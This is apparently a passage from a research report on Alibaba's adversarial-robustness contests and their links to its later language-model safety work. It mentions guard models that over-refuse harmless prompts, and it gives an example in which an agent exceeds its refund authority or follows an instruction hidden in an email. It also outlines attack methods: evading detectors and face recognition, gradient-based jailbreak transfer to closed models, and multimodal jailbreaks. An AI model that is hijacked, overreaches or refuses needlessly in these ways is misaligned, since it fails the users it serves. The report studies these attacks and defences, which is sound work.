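| RealAI | ? | ARES, contests | Tsinghua, Alibaba, state bodies |
| Ant Group | ? | ? | ? |

### Toolkits from Baidu and Huawei

Liu Yan, who publishes as Dou Goodman, led the AI security team at X-Lab, a Baidu security research unit, and started AdvBox, according to the InfoconDB speaker profile *Liu Yan (Dou Goodman)*. In *Advbox*, Goodman, Hao and colleagues (2020) describe a toolkit with six attacks, including FGSM and PGD, and six defences, including adversarial training. They built the attack code on Foolbox, an existing open-source library, and added support for PaddlePaddle, Baidu's deep-learning software. They also added a benchmark called Perceptron, which also tests models against rotation, blur and bad weather.

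At DEF CON China, a hacker conference, X-Lab's team also demonstrated a T-shirt pattern that hid the wearer from an open-source object detector. The paper illustrates this with a printed sheet that hid whichever of two men it covered, but gives no success rate. In 2019, Goodman and Hao gave a conference talk on attacking a real pornography-detection service, the kind of filter that Alibaba's security department ran.

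Goodman and colleagues complained that neither cloud companies nor traditional security companies paid much attention to these attacks. Baidu's own products may have been an example of this neglect, since its filter let through more of the disguised abuse in the TextShield tests than the other three companies' filters did.

Huawei's MindArmour library is part of its deep-learning framework, MindSpore. One module creates and detects adversarial examples, strengthens models and measures the results. Another does fuzz testing, feeding a program many varied inputs to find ones that make it fail. A third deals with privacy.

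A code example published alongside a description of MindArmour designs a face mask to fool Huawei's own face-recognition model. In the one targeted test it reports, the model's confidence in the correct identity fell from 26.67 to 1.82, and its confidence in the target identity rose from 0.95 to 10.96. If these are percentages, the mask made the wrong person the top answer with only 11% confidence, and a system that required a stronger match would have rejected the wearer. The test covered only one pair of identities, and the code appears to have used digital images rather than photographs of a printed mask.

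Much less is known about Tencent. Its Yunding Lab spoke at a 2018 event on AI security in Las Vegas, according to GeekPwn, the event's organiser. A team called Blade, probably Tencent's security group of that name, won a prize there. Ant Group's work in this field before 2023 is unconfirmed.

### Contests with the same rules and people

The 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD), run by the hacking contest GeekPwn, links Google's first contest with Alibaba's. Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, organised that first contest at NIPS in 2017 under Alexey Kurakin. Kurakin then co-directed CAAD with Ian Goodfellow, also of Google Brain, and Dawn Song of Berkeley. Tsinghua's Jun Zhu was an adviser or judge. These details come from a TechNode article (2018) that GeekPwn sponsored.

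CAAD offered $100,000 in prizes and had three tracks, for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Alibaba set the same three tasks in its IJCAI-19 contest the following year. *CAAD 2018* (2018), by the team that won both attack tracks, describes CAAD's rules as nearly identical to those of Google's 2017 contest. Entrants could build on the entries to Google's contest, which were open source by then.

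A change in scoring made the defence track much harder in 2018. A defence had earned credit in 2017 for each adversarial image it classified correctly, but now it earned credit for a photograph only if it classified every attacker's version correctly. A defence that resisted each of 48 attacks on 95% of photographs would resist all 48 on only 8.5% of them (0.95⁴⁸) if its failures were independent. The real figure would be higher, because attacks tend to succeed on the same photographs.

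Tsinghua's denoiser, the best defence of 2017, averaged 95% accuracy over all of that year's attacks. The 2018 rule was stricter, counting an image as correct only if the defence classified it correctly under every attack. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* gives the denoiser an accuracy of 13.4% under this rule, against just three attacks. The two tests used different sets of attacks, so the rule may not explain the whole drop. None of the Alibaba rounds with a known scoring rule used the stricter one, so a defence could score well in them despite a serious weakness to one kind of attack.

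GeekPwn also staged live matches. Tsinghua's TSAIL group won in Las Vegas in August and came third in Shanghai in October, where a pair from Facebook and Johns Hopkins University won. GeekPwn gave a special mention in Shanghai to a team called USTC-ALIBABA, presumably from the University of Science and Technology of China and Alibaba. If so, Alibaba staff were competing in this format about four months before the company's own contest was due to start.

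Tsinghua's group continued to organise contests after its work with Alibaba. *Artificial Intelligence Security Competition (AISC)* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest with tracks on deepfakes, autonomous driving and face recognition. The paper's first author, Yinpeng Dong, had helped to run Alibaba's 2021 contests. Tsinghua and RealAI organised the contest without Alibaba, working with the Zhongguancun Laboratory and a national response team for cyberattacks on industrial control systems.

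Microsoft helped to run a contest with similar targets the same year, the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC). Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022), a review by one of the other organisers, describes two tasks: altering photographs so that a face-recognition system would mistake the person shown for someone else, and altering phishing pages so that a detector would miss them. An altered page had to look identical to the original in a browser, as a real phisher would need. The limits on pixel changes in some of Alibaba's rounds reflected the constraints on real attackers less closely.

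The top entrants' methods would have been familiar to Tianchi competitors. The winner of the face task pasted part of the victim's face into the photograph and refined the result with Square, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. The runner-up's team ran PGD or a close variant on several surrogate models and transferred the results. But first prize was $3,000, compared with $20,000 in Alibaba's 2021 contests.

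Contests outside China used the same format and methods, and some were also run repeatedly. The 2022 event was the fourth MLSEC, and earlier ones had included malware, according to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022). Contests in both settings also relied on a few people. Kurakin led the 2017 contest, co-directed CAAD and helped to organise the *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, while Dong and Zhu were repeatedly involved in China. The most distinctively Chinese features were the task of disguising abuse in Chinese characters and, in 2022, the state bodies among the organisers. The Google and Microsoft contests had no known equivalent of Alibaba's fast track into campus hiring.

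### Captchas that attack the bot

An adversarial captcha reverses the usual roles, because the website's operator alters the picture to fool a model used by someone running bots. The operator doesn't know which model that is, so they need a transfer attack, the kind that entrants practised in the ImageNet contests. They have more freedom than the entrants did, because the changes can be obvious as long as people can still solve the puzzle.

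Alibaba Security's Turing Lab was already making such captchas around the time of the IJCAI-19 contest, according to Alibaba Cloud Developer. In *Text Captcha Is Dead?*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2020) then reported on a large-scale deployment, probably on an Alibaba platform, since two of Alibaba's contest organisers, Yuefeng Chen and Yuan He, were co-authors. Whether it used the Turing Lab's system is unconfirmed. Shi and colleagues criticised some earlier designs for requiring knowledge of the solver's model, which a website rarely has.

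People who run captcha solvers can respond by cleaning up the images or retraining their models, so the test software described in *Adversarial CAPTCHAs* (2019) included ten image-processing methods and nine captcha-solving attacks. A researcher at JD, another large online retailer, worked on the same problem with IBM and two universities. *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) reports that their captchas held up even when the solver's owner used adversarial training, processed the images first or labelled captchas by hand. *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (Xu, Yan and Yu, 2023) still treats such countermeasures as a potential threat.

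A transfer attack that would score poorly in a contest could still make automated abuse more expensive, because a captcha can be useful without stopping every bot. If the attack cuts a solver's success rate from 90% to 30%, the bot needs an average of 3.3 attempts per puzzle instead of 1.1, and the extra failures give the site a reason to block it.

### The organisers' papers and software

Chen, He, Hui Xue and their colleague Xiaofeng Mao also studied how to make image classifiers more robust. In *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021), Mao, Qi and colleagues changed one part of a small vision transformer at a time and measured the accuracy of each version under FGSM attack. The unmodified model's accuracy was 22.3%.

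Two changes to the vision transformer improved accuracy under attack the most. The model normally processes each patch of the image separately between attention steps, and letting neighbouring patches share information there raised accuracy to 31.9%. Replacing the "classification token", which combines information from the patches, with an average over all patches gave 28.4%. Restricting each patch to comparisons with nearby patches lowered accuracy to 21.0%.

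They combined the useful changes into the Robust Vision Transformer (RVT), then added a new way to encode each patch's position and randomly altered individual patches during training. The table compares the small version with DeiT-S, a standard transformer of about the same size. Corruption error measures mistakes on images damaged by noise, blur, weather and digital effects, so lower is better.

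| Model | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.9% | 40.7% | 16.7% | 54.6 |
| RVT-S* | 81.9% | 51.8% | 28.2% | 49.4 |

RVT beat DeiT-S on every measure but was not robust by the contests' standards, so a better design evidently can't replace adversarial training. PGD fooled RVT on 72% of images with a budget of 1, presumably one level out of 255, while the 2021 contest on defended classifiers allowed four levels on ImageNet.

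Mao, Chen and colleagues wrote in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (2022) that adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, which limited its usefulness in industrial products. They had noticed that it often improves language models, and thought this might be because text consists of separate symbols. An altered text can look like a real typing error, whereas pixel noise rarely looks like anything in a real photograph.

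Their method, discrete adversarial training (DAT), therefore turns images into something like words:

1. A network called VQGAN represents each patch of the image as a list of numbers and replaces it with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook of "visual words". It then redraws the image from those entries.
2. The developer computes the gradient of the classifier's loss on the redrawn image and adds a small multiple of it to the original.
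3. VQGAN redraws the altered image, and the classifier trains on the result.

Suppose the codebook has only two entries, 0 and 1. A patch with the value 0.48 becomes 0, but if the attack moves it to 0.52, it becomes 1 and the redrawn patch changes visibly. A patch at 0.10 would still become 0 after the same shift. The attack therefore changes only some of the visual words, and the classifier still receives a fairly natural-looking image.

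On the largest model tested, DAT reduced corruption error from 33.92 to 31.40, a record at the time. Accuracy rose from 26.36% to 32.77% on images with altered textures and from 86.90% to 87.02% on ordinary images. On a standard ResNet50, accuracy under FGSM rose from 12.2% to 30.7%. But FGSM is a weak one-step attack and the only white-box attack in the main comparison, so there is better evidence for DAT's resistance to natural changes than to a determined attacker.

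The code for the DAT paper was to be released in EasyRobust, a library that Mao, Chen and colleagues later described in *EasyRobust* (2025). Hang Su, who had announced the 2021 contests for Tsinghua, was a co-author. Only five of the library's 27 methods for making models more robust address adversarial examples. The others deal with natural changes, such as damaged images, sketches or unusual backgrounds.

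EasyRobust's most robust model, an adversarially trained Swin-B transformer, was 47.42% accurate under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 75.05%, about 8 percentage points below the RVT paper's figure for an ordinary Swin-B. The larger Swin-L from ARES-Bench was over 60% accurate under attack at the same limit, so EasyRobust did not include the partnership's strongest defence.

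The RVT paper had found that comparing patches only within small windows, as Swin does, harms robustness. Yet after adversarial training, EasyRobust's Swin-B scored 47.42%, compared with 43.04% for ViT-B/16, a standard transformer. The two models differ in other ways too, but a design choice that makes an ordinary model less robust may not have the same effect on an adversarially trained one.

### Why Alibaba did this work

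Alibaba's work on captchas and text filters clearly served its business. The captchas were deployed on a large scale, and in 2020 Alibaba was integrating TextShield into its commercial filter. The logo contest addressed counterfeit goods, and Yuan He worked on content moderation. But there is no sign that RVT, DAT or any winning contest entry went into a product. Alibaba's staff also doubted that ordinary adversarial training was much use in industry. Yet every target in the contest on defended classifiers was adversarially trained, so they probably learned little from it about their own filters.

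Most of the image work looks like ordinary academic research. Chen and colleagues wrote that the unrestricted ImageNet contest was meant to speed up academic research on robustness. RVT and DAT had university co-authors, used public data and were meant to set records on public benchmarks. Academic researchers also worry about losing accuracy on ordinary images when they improve robustness, though the emphasis in DAT on keeping that accuracy also suits a company that needs to avoid rejecting honest sellers' photographs.

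The Tianchi contests offered a fast track into campus hiring, which a purely scientific contest wouldn't need. This is direct evidence that recruitment was a motive, but only for the contests. Publicity was probably another motive, as it was elsewhere. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, the report on Google's contest, cites an *MIT Technology Review* article as evidence that the contest had raised awareness. Adversa AI ends its review by urging companies to test their models and hire experts, and includes a button for booking a demonstration of its own services.

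The organisers evidently wanted to find out which attacks were best, as well as to gain publicity. The final of the unrestricted contest had 20 finalists, 5,000 images and five annotators, so judging it could have required up to 500,000 comparisons, far more than Alibaba needed to attract students or press coverage.

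## From the contests to the security of language models at Alibaba

The best evidence that the contests shaped Alibaba's later security work would be a model or test that used something from them, such as a winning attack, a dataset or code. Shared authors are weaker evidence, because someone who organised an image contest in 2021 and co-wrote a paper on language models in 2025 may have applied what they learned from the contest, or may just have changed subject along with the rest of the field.

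The main sources are two papers from a group called Alibaba AAIG. *Oyster-I* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained to give safe but useful answers to risky questions. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model, which checks the messages going into and out of another model. Both papers deal with jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse.

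### Who moved to language models

The table shows where the contests' organisers and some entrants are credited in the two papers. A question mark means that the name matches but the person may be different.

| Person | Part in the contests | Oyster-I | YuFeng-XGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuefeng Chen | Alibaba organiser | Adviser | Core contributor |
| Hui Xue | Alibaba organiser | Coordination group | Core contributor |
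| Yuan He, Xiaofeng Mao, Chao Li | Alibaba organisers | Not listed | Not listed |
| Yinpeng Dong, Hang Su, Jun Zhu | Tsinghua organisers | Advisers | Not listed |
| Tianyu Pang | Tsinghua organiser | Not listed | Not listed |
| Xiaojun Jia | Second in the logo contest | Lead author | Not listed |
| Xingxing Wei | Co-wrote the seventh-placed detection entry | Adviser | Not listed |
| Yichi Zhang | Second in the unrestricted contest | Adviser? | Not listed |
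| Chang Liu | Second in the unrestricted contest | Lead author? | Not listed |
| Chuanbiao Song | Fourth against the defended classifiers | Not listed | Not listed |

Seven of the 30 people credited on Oyster-I had organised or entered the contests, and two others may have. The adviser Yichi Zhang is probably the Tsinghua entrant, since someone of that name wrote a 2025 paper on jailbreaks with Dong and Wei. The other possible match, Chang Liu, can't be confirmed because the name is too common.

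Most of these people had supporting roles. Jia is the only certain match among the ten lead authors. Xue is in a group credited with evaluation, project management and coordination, and was already leading a large team in 2019, so the credit may reflect management more than technical ideas. Chen and Xue are among the nine core contributors to YuFeng-XGuard, which is stronger evidence that they were directly involved.

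Ranjie Duan, the first-listed author of Oyster-I, is not known to have taken part in a contest. But Duan had worked with Chen, Mao and Xue on RVT and DAT, Alibaba's methods for making image classifiers more robust, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists Duan as a member of Alibaba AAIG. Jinfeng Li, a core contributor to YuFeng-XGuard, has the same name as the first author of the paper on TextShield, Alibaba's defence against disguised abuse. These links connect the language-model work to Alibaba's earlier robustness research, not to the contests.

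Other contest participants moved to research on language models outside these two projects. Jia and Pang co-wrote a 2024 paper on using gradients to improve jailbreaks. Jia also co-wrote an AAAI 2026 paper, cited in *SafeEvo* (2026), on keeping a model safe while a developer fine-tunes it. Song may have joined Ant Group. Mao was still publishing on image robustness in 2025.

### How Oyster-I answers risky questions

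Duan and colleagues observe that many people who ask risky questions mean no harm. A worried parent might ask about an unproven remedy for a sick child and, if the model refuses, may turn to a worse source. The researchers therefore treat a conversation as a Stackelberg game, in which the first player chooses the move that will work out best once the second has reacted. The model moves first, so it should consider what the user will do after reading its answer.

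The method has four main steps:

1. **Assess the risk.** The model considers the subject, the severity and the user's likely intent.
2. **Choose a target.** It aims for the most helpful answer that is still safe, which the researchers call the "pearl point".
3. **Reason towards it.** The model works out what the user needs, which safety rules apply and how to respond.
4. **Revise the reasoning.** While preparing the training data, the researchers used feedback on each chain of reasoning to improve it over several rounds. They call this "linguistic backpropagation", after the procedure that sends error signals back through a neural network.

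They trained two models of 14 billion parameters on 33,170 examples, of which 2,200, about 7%, were jailbreaks. One version of each model learned by imitating good answers. A second version used ORPO, which also teaches a model to prefer better answers to worse ones. The table shows the results for the model based on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, with higher scores better in every row.

| Test | Original model | Imitation | ORPO |
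|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 82.75 | 84.33 | 84.20 |
| Four public safety tests | 94.73 | 98.07 | 98.12 |
| Jailbreaks | 76.31 | 82.14 | 92.54 |
| Constructive answers | 47.54 | 53.36 | 56.27 |

The gain in general ability is doubtful. It depends on HumanEval, a set of programming problems on which the original model scored only 70.12. The same model scored 92.07 on HumanEval-Plus, which adds stricter tests to those problems. A program that passes the stricter tests should also pass the ordinary ones, so the 70.12 is probably an error. Without HumanEval, the ORPO version's gain of 1.45 points becomes a loss of 0.17. Its scores also fell on most tests of comprehension and common sense.

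The improvement against jailbreaks is much larger, but the evidence for it has limits. Alibaba built the test, Strata-Sword, from 700 prompts in Chinese and English. The prompts were fixed, so the results don't show how Oyster-I would perform against an attacker who studied it and adapted. Oyster-I also had no clear lead over other safety training. Among models based on the same DeepSeek model, the ORPO version of Oyster-I scored 90.81 and RealSafe scored 92.33. Oyster-I's advantage over RealSafe was in constructive answers, where it scored 55.27 to RealSafe's 33.33.

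### Scoring helpfulness and safety together

The constructive score combines safety with a rating of how willing a user would be to use the model again. The published averages closely follow

C = R − β(1 − S),

where R is the average willingness to return, S is the share of answers judged safe, and β is the penalty for an unsafe answer. Duan and colleagues set β to 2. A safe answer that fully satisfies the user therefore earns 1, a safe refusal that satisfies nobody earns 0, and an unsafe answer that fully satisfies the user earns −1.

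In human ratings, Oyster-I and OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then new, both scored 0.50. GPT-5's answers were more satisfying, with an R of 0.720 compared with 0.600, but 11.0% of them were unsafe, compared with 5.0% of Oyster-I's. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 would have led 0.61 to 0.55, and with a penalty of 3, Oyster-I would have led 0.45 to 0.39. The ranking therefore depends on how heavily unsafe answers should be penalized, which experiments can't determine.

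The result also depends on the judge. The researchers used the language model QwQ-32B as their main judge because human ratings were expensive and hard to reproduce. It rated 2.1% of Oyster-I's answers and 6.3% of GPT-5's as unsafe, about half the human figures, and put GPT-5 ahead overall. The mean squared error between human and automatic safety ratings was 0.089. Since each rating was either safe or unsafe, the two judges must have disagreed on about 9% of answers. QwQ-32B had also helped to refine the training data, so it may have favoured answers in the style it had helped to create.

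Revising the reasoning also had mixed effects. On a set of jailbreaks, two rounds of revision raised the safety score of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.47 to 0.68. On ordinary harmful requests, its full refusals rose from 55.6% to 63.6%, but full compliance also rose, from 29.3% to 31.3%, as partial refusals fell by ten percentage points.

### A guard model with adjustable rules

YuFeng-XGuard works more like the filters that Alibaba's security department already ran. It has two versions, with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, both built on Qwen3. The researchers trained the larger one on 2.8 million examples labelled by other language models, then trained the smaller one to imitate it.

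The guard first outputs a single token for a category, such as "economic crimes" or "safe". The probability it assigns to that token is its confidence. The operator sets a threshold for each category, and the system blocks a message if the confidence reaches it. Suppose the guard puts a message in "economic crimes" with a confidence of 0.62. A bank with a threshold of 0.5 would block it, and a forum with a threshold of 0.7 would let it through. The guard can then write an explanation, but the system doesn't have to wait for it.

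An operator can also add or change rules by describing them in the guard's instructions, without retraining it. Lin and colleagues tested this on a simulated marketplace moderation task, with new rules such as a ban on goods that infringe intellectual property. The guard caught 84% of violations, and 99% of the items it flagged were real violations. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model of the same size, did slightly better when it reasoned at length first, but that takes much more computing. When a rule widened or narrowed an existing category, the guard caught 89% of violations, but about a third of its alarms were false.

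Lin and colleagues measured resistance to jailbreaks partly with BreakShell, a set of prompts they attribute to Alibaba's 2025 Global AI Security Challenge. This is the clearest known case of an Alibaba contest contributing material to the company's work on language-model security. But the contest came later than the Security AI Challenger series, and no link between the two is confirmed.

The larger guard's F1 score on BreakShell was 98.4%. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of attacks caught, and precision, the share of alarms that were correct. If every prompt in BreakShell is an attack, precision is 100% and recall is F1/(2 − F1), so the guard would have missed about 3% of the attacks. Qwen3Guard, a competing guard from Alibaba's Qwen team, would have missed about 9% in strict mode and 48% in loose mode. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their guard may fail against new or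 adaptive attacks, and they recommend continued testing by people who try to break it.

### Later contests on Tianchi

The Global AI Defense Challenge of 2024 kept the contest format but had different hosts: Ant Group, the China Society of Image and Graphics, and the Greater China branch of the Cloud Security Alliance. AAP lists Alibaba Cloud and Tsinghua among the organisers, but not Alibaba's security department. Since Alibaba Cloud owns Tianchi, it may have done little more than take registrations.

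One track tested text-to-image models. Entrants wrote descriptions meant to make the models produce "problematic images", so that developers could find and fix the weaknesses. This reversed the 2021 task, in which entrants altered pictures so that a model would describe them wrongly. In the text-to-image track, entrants had no original picture to preserve, and a result counted only if the generated image broke a content rule. How the organisers decided which images were problematic is unconfirmed.

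The other track was more like Alibaba's older rounds, which had included a contest on forged images. Entrants built software to detect tampered financial documents, using more than a million fake samples. There is no evidence that the 2024 organisers reused data or code from the earlier contest.

PR Newswire's *The Global AI Defense Challenge 2024 Announces Winners Across Two Competition Tracks* (2024) reports more than 3,200 participants from 18 countries and regions. As with the Tianchi team counts, many may have registered without submitting anything. The event returned in 2025 with tracks on images, video and audio, and Ant Group announced a prize pool of more than $120,000, up from $75,000. In 2026 Tianchi hosted IJCAI's *The OpenClaw Security Attack and Defense Challenge*, in which entrants tried to make AI agents take harmful actions in a simulated environment. No link between this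 contest and Alibaba's security department is confirmed.

The format alone is weak evidence of the influence of Alibaba's series, because such contests were already common and an organiser in 2024 could have copied the format from many places. Singapore held one on language models, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure Large Language Models (LLMs) Track 1* lists the winners.

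### What carries over from image attacks

Image attacks carry over most directly to models that take images as well as text, such as the GPT and Claude models that recent transfer attacks have fooled. Jia and Duan co-wrote two 2024 papers on jailbreaking such models, one of which optimises an image and a text prompt together. Oyster-I handles only text, and Duan and colleagues leave multimodal models to future work.

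Transfer also works with text alone. An attacker can use an open model's gradients to find wording that weakens the effect of its safety training, then try the same wording on a closed model. Jia and Pang's 2024 paper improved on a method of this kind. Jia had entered Alibaba's contests and Pang had helped organise them. Their paper wasn't an Alibaba project, but it is good evidence that people with experience of image attacks could apply it to language models.

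A threat model is just as useful for text, but the researchers stated theirs less precisely than the contest organisers did. Strata-Sword sorts jailbreaks into direct commands, reworded requests and attacks that need several steps of reasoning. These categories describe the prompts, but not how much the attacker knows about the model or how many attempts they get. An attacker who can try a thousand prompts and keep the best is more dangerous than one who gets a single attempt, even if both write the same kind of prompt.

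In the 2021 unrestricted contest, five people compared each altered picture with the original. Oyster-I also used human judges. Two safety experts rated each answer and settled disagreements by discussion. To rate satisfaction, they imagined themselves as the user described in a short profile. These satisfaction ratings are probably less reliable than judgments about what an image shows, because it is harder to guess whether a distressed person would come back for more advice than to see whether a picture still shows a dog.

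### Why robustness is harder to measure in language models

The image contests limited how much an attacker could change the pixels, and the limit was small enough that the correct answer stayed the same. Jailbreaks have no equivalent limit. They can be any length and need not share any words with a simpler version of the same request.

Gradients are also harder to use because, as in attacks on text filters, a small step rarely produces a valid replacement. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) represents a prompt as a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, where a token is a word or a piece of one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token sequences. Nobody can check them all, and there is no simple calculation, like the one for the three-pixel classifier, to prove that none of them works as an attack.

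Changing the wording can also change the right answer. Duan and colleagues give the example of a scientist who wants to analyse the components of a drug. The same chemistry might help a criminal, so whether the model should answer depends on who is asking and why. The correct label for an image, by contrast, does not depend on who submits it.

Even when people agree on what a model should do, a program may misclassify its response. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses fixed rules to detect successful attacks and keywords to detect refusals, and acknowledges that these methods may miss subtler cases. For example, a keyword test could count an answer as a refusal if it begins with an apology but then gives the harmful instructions. In the image contests, by contrast, the program only had to compare two class labels.

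A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing everything. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore measures harmful compliance and unnecessary refusal together. The image contest proposed by Brown and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by requiring a minimum accuracy on clean images. But a test of language models needs a more complicated rule, because refusal is often the right response to a harmful request. Unnecessary refusals remain common in guard models. On a test designed around harmless prompts that sound dangerous, YuFeng-XGuard had the highest F1 score of the models compared, at only 41.9%.

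Refusal is an even worse measure for AI agents, which can send messages or spend money. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) calls an action a aligned only if it meets three conditions at once:

S*(a) = C(a) ∧ R(a) ∧ B(a).

C means that the action does what the user wanted, R that it stays within the authority the user gave, and B that nobody has hijacked the agent with hidden instructions. The symbol ∧ means "and". Suppose a shop asks an agent to refund one order. If the agent refunds every order from that customer, it exceeds its authority. If it sends the money elsewhere because of an instruction hidden in an email, someone has hijacked it. If it refuses to refund anything, it fails the user, although it could pass as safe on a test that counts refusals. A single success rate, like those used in the image contests, does not distinguish these failures.

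### The case against a strong link

Much of what Alibaba needed for language-model safety came from outside image robustness. YuFeng-XGuard takes its 28 risk categories from S-Eval, a safety test for language models. They include fraud, threats, pornography and other material familiar to content moderators, which Alibaba's security staff had dealt with long before language models became popular. One example in Oyster-I is a request for insults partly written in Pinyin, which resembles the disguises that TextShield was built to undo. Experience with filtering text was probably more useful here than work on image robustness.

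The training methods also draw little on image attacks. Both projects taught models to imitate good outputs, and Oyster-I's best versions also learned from preferences between answers. Standard adversarial training recomputes attacks against the current model during training, but neither project did this. Oyster-I's prepared jailbreaks are closer to the fixed training sets of round 8, but researchers had collected fixed examples for training long before that contest. There is also no sign that either project used ARES, EasyRobust or a winning contest entry.

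*Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2024) had three co-authors from Alibaba, none of whom had co-written the report on the 2021 unrestricted contest. One of them, Yingshui Tan, later joined the coordination group for Oyster-I, so experience of language-model safety also reached that project from elsewhere in the company.

The Qwen team's guard models provide a rough comparison, since the contest organisers had no known part in them. In Lin and colleagues' tests of the 8-billion-parameter versions, YuFeng-XGuard did better on jailbreak prompts, with an average F1 score of 97.6% against 93.7% for Qwen3Guard in strict mode. Qwen3Guard did better on multilingual prompts, with 85.7% against 83.9%. Meta, Google and OpenAI also built guard models, so Alibaba would probably have had a capable one even without the contests.
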